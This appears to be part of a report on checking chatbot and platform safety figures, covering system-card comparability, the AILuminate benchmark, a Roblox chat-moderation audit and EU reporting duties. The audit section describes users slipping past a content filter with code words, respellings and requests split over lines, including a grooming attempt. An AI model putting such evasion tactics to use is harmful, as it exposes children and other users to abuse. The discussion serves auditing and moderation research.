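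Companies can share conversations if users agree. Meta released more than 353,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 after removing identifying details. People who agree to publication may behave differently from those who refuse, but researchers can still relabel the chatbot's replies and check the rate the company published.

Another defence is that an imperfect figure can still show a trend if its errors stay the same. This holds within the Astra card, because OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor on the same tests. It holds less well between cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change over time, and that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older cards. A published rate could drop just because the test became harder.

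### Outside checks and the Roblox audit

Some outsiders run their own tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, built the AILuminate benchmark, which gives different companies' models the same prompts. Developers control neither the prompts nor the model that judges the responses, but the results are still weak evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary use. In notes on an early version, MLCommons warned that the benchmark used artificial single prompts and that its judging model made errors.

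Commentators also scrutinise the system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) went through the new models' card section by section two days after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared. Commentators can catch weak arguments or missing results this way, but they cannot check the figures by counting the chatbots' replies again.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined what a company's filter let through on its live service. Roblox offers no tool for collecting players' chat, so they built their own method:

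1. They recorded 336 hours of the chat window in four popular games, on public servers for players aged 9 and over and for those aged 13 and over.
2. Software converted the video into text. It recovered 91.76% of the messages in a sample of 10,731 that the researchers had transcribed by hand.
3. They removed names and personal details from the resulting 2,040,839 messages, which came from 105,214 users, and grouped them into blocks of 50 so that each message had some context.
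4. They labelled 2,000 blocks by hand and used these to compare four language models. The best one then labelled the rest on the researchers' own machines, so no chats went to an outside company.
5. They read samples of the blocks that the model was most confident were unsafe, and stopped when further samples revealed no new kinds of violation.

Roblox replaces the text that its filter catches with hash signs, which appeared in 4.3% of the messages. The researchers found sexual content, bullying, threats and attempts to groom children in the messages that remained visible. One player asked for another's address by typing "what add" and then "dress". A filter that checks each message alone could easily miss a request split like this.

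The researchers also read 12,612 messages involving 94 users whose messages the filter had caught before. These users tried code words, altered spellings and sentences split over several lines, and some sent messages to test what the filter would allow. SimSimi had the same problem with respelled messages, and a count of filtered messages would not reveal it.

Kaushik and Hasan reported their own model's errors, which most developers do not. On the hand-labelled blocks, the model caught 71% of the unsafe ones (recall), and 31% of those it flagged were unsafe (precision). They call their results a lower bound because the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks. This holds for the violations that people confirmed, but not for the number of blocks flagged, which false alarms inflate. At these error rates, the true number of unsafe blocks would be 0.44 times the number flagged (precision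 divided by recall, 0.314 / 0.714). Kaushik and Hasan sensibly advise readers to use the counts to compare categories, not as exact estimates.

The audit cannot measure wrongful blocks, because the hash signs hide what the filter removed. It also covers only four games. The recordings date from 2024 and 2025, and Roblox may have improved the filter since then.

Roblox (2025) reports that its voice chat classifier, which is separate from its text filter, has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall 92% higher than the first version's. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, the first version's recall was at most 52%, so it missed at least 48% of violations. Roblox gives only the improvement, so the new version's recall could still be low. At the peak load of 8,300 requests a second, a 1% false positive rate could mean up to 83 false flags a second.

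An auditor could use much the same method on Grok's public replies on X. For private chatbots, an auditor would need conversations donated by users, access from the company or test accounts. With test accounts, the auditor could also measure wrongful blocks, because they would know what every blocked message said. But the test messages would be scripted, so the auditor could not use them to learn how often ordinary users run into a problem.

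### Legal duties to report

Some laws require AI developers to report on safety, but they mostly concern dangers other than toxic language. In its September card, Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act among the rules it has to meet. The safety requirements in both focus on severe, large-scale risks, such as help with weapons. A developer can meet them without publishing how often its chatbot insults people.

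The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including complaints, reversed decisions, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Small companies are largely exempt. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company detects violations, handles users' reports and acts against accounts, but it covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the act.

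The act also requires yearly independent audits, but only of very large platforms and search engines, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X, where Grok posts its public replies, is one of them. A companion app with a few million users is not required to have these audits, even if its users exchange hundreds of messages a day with a single character.
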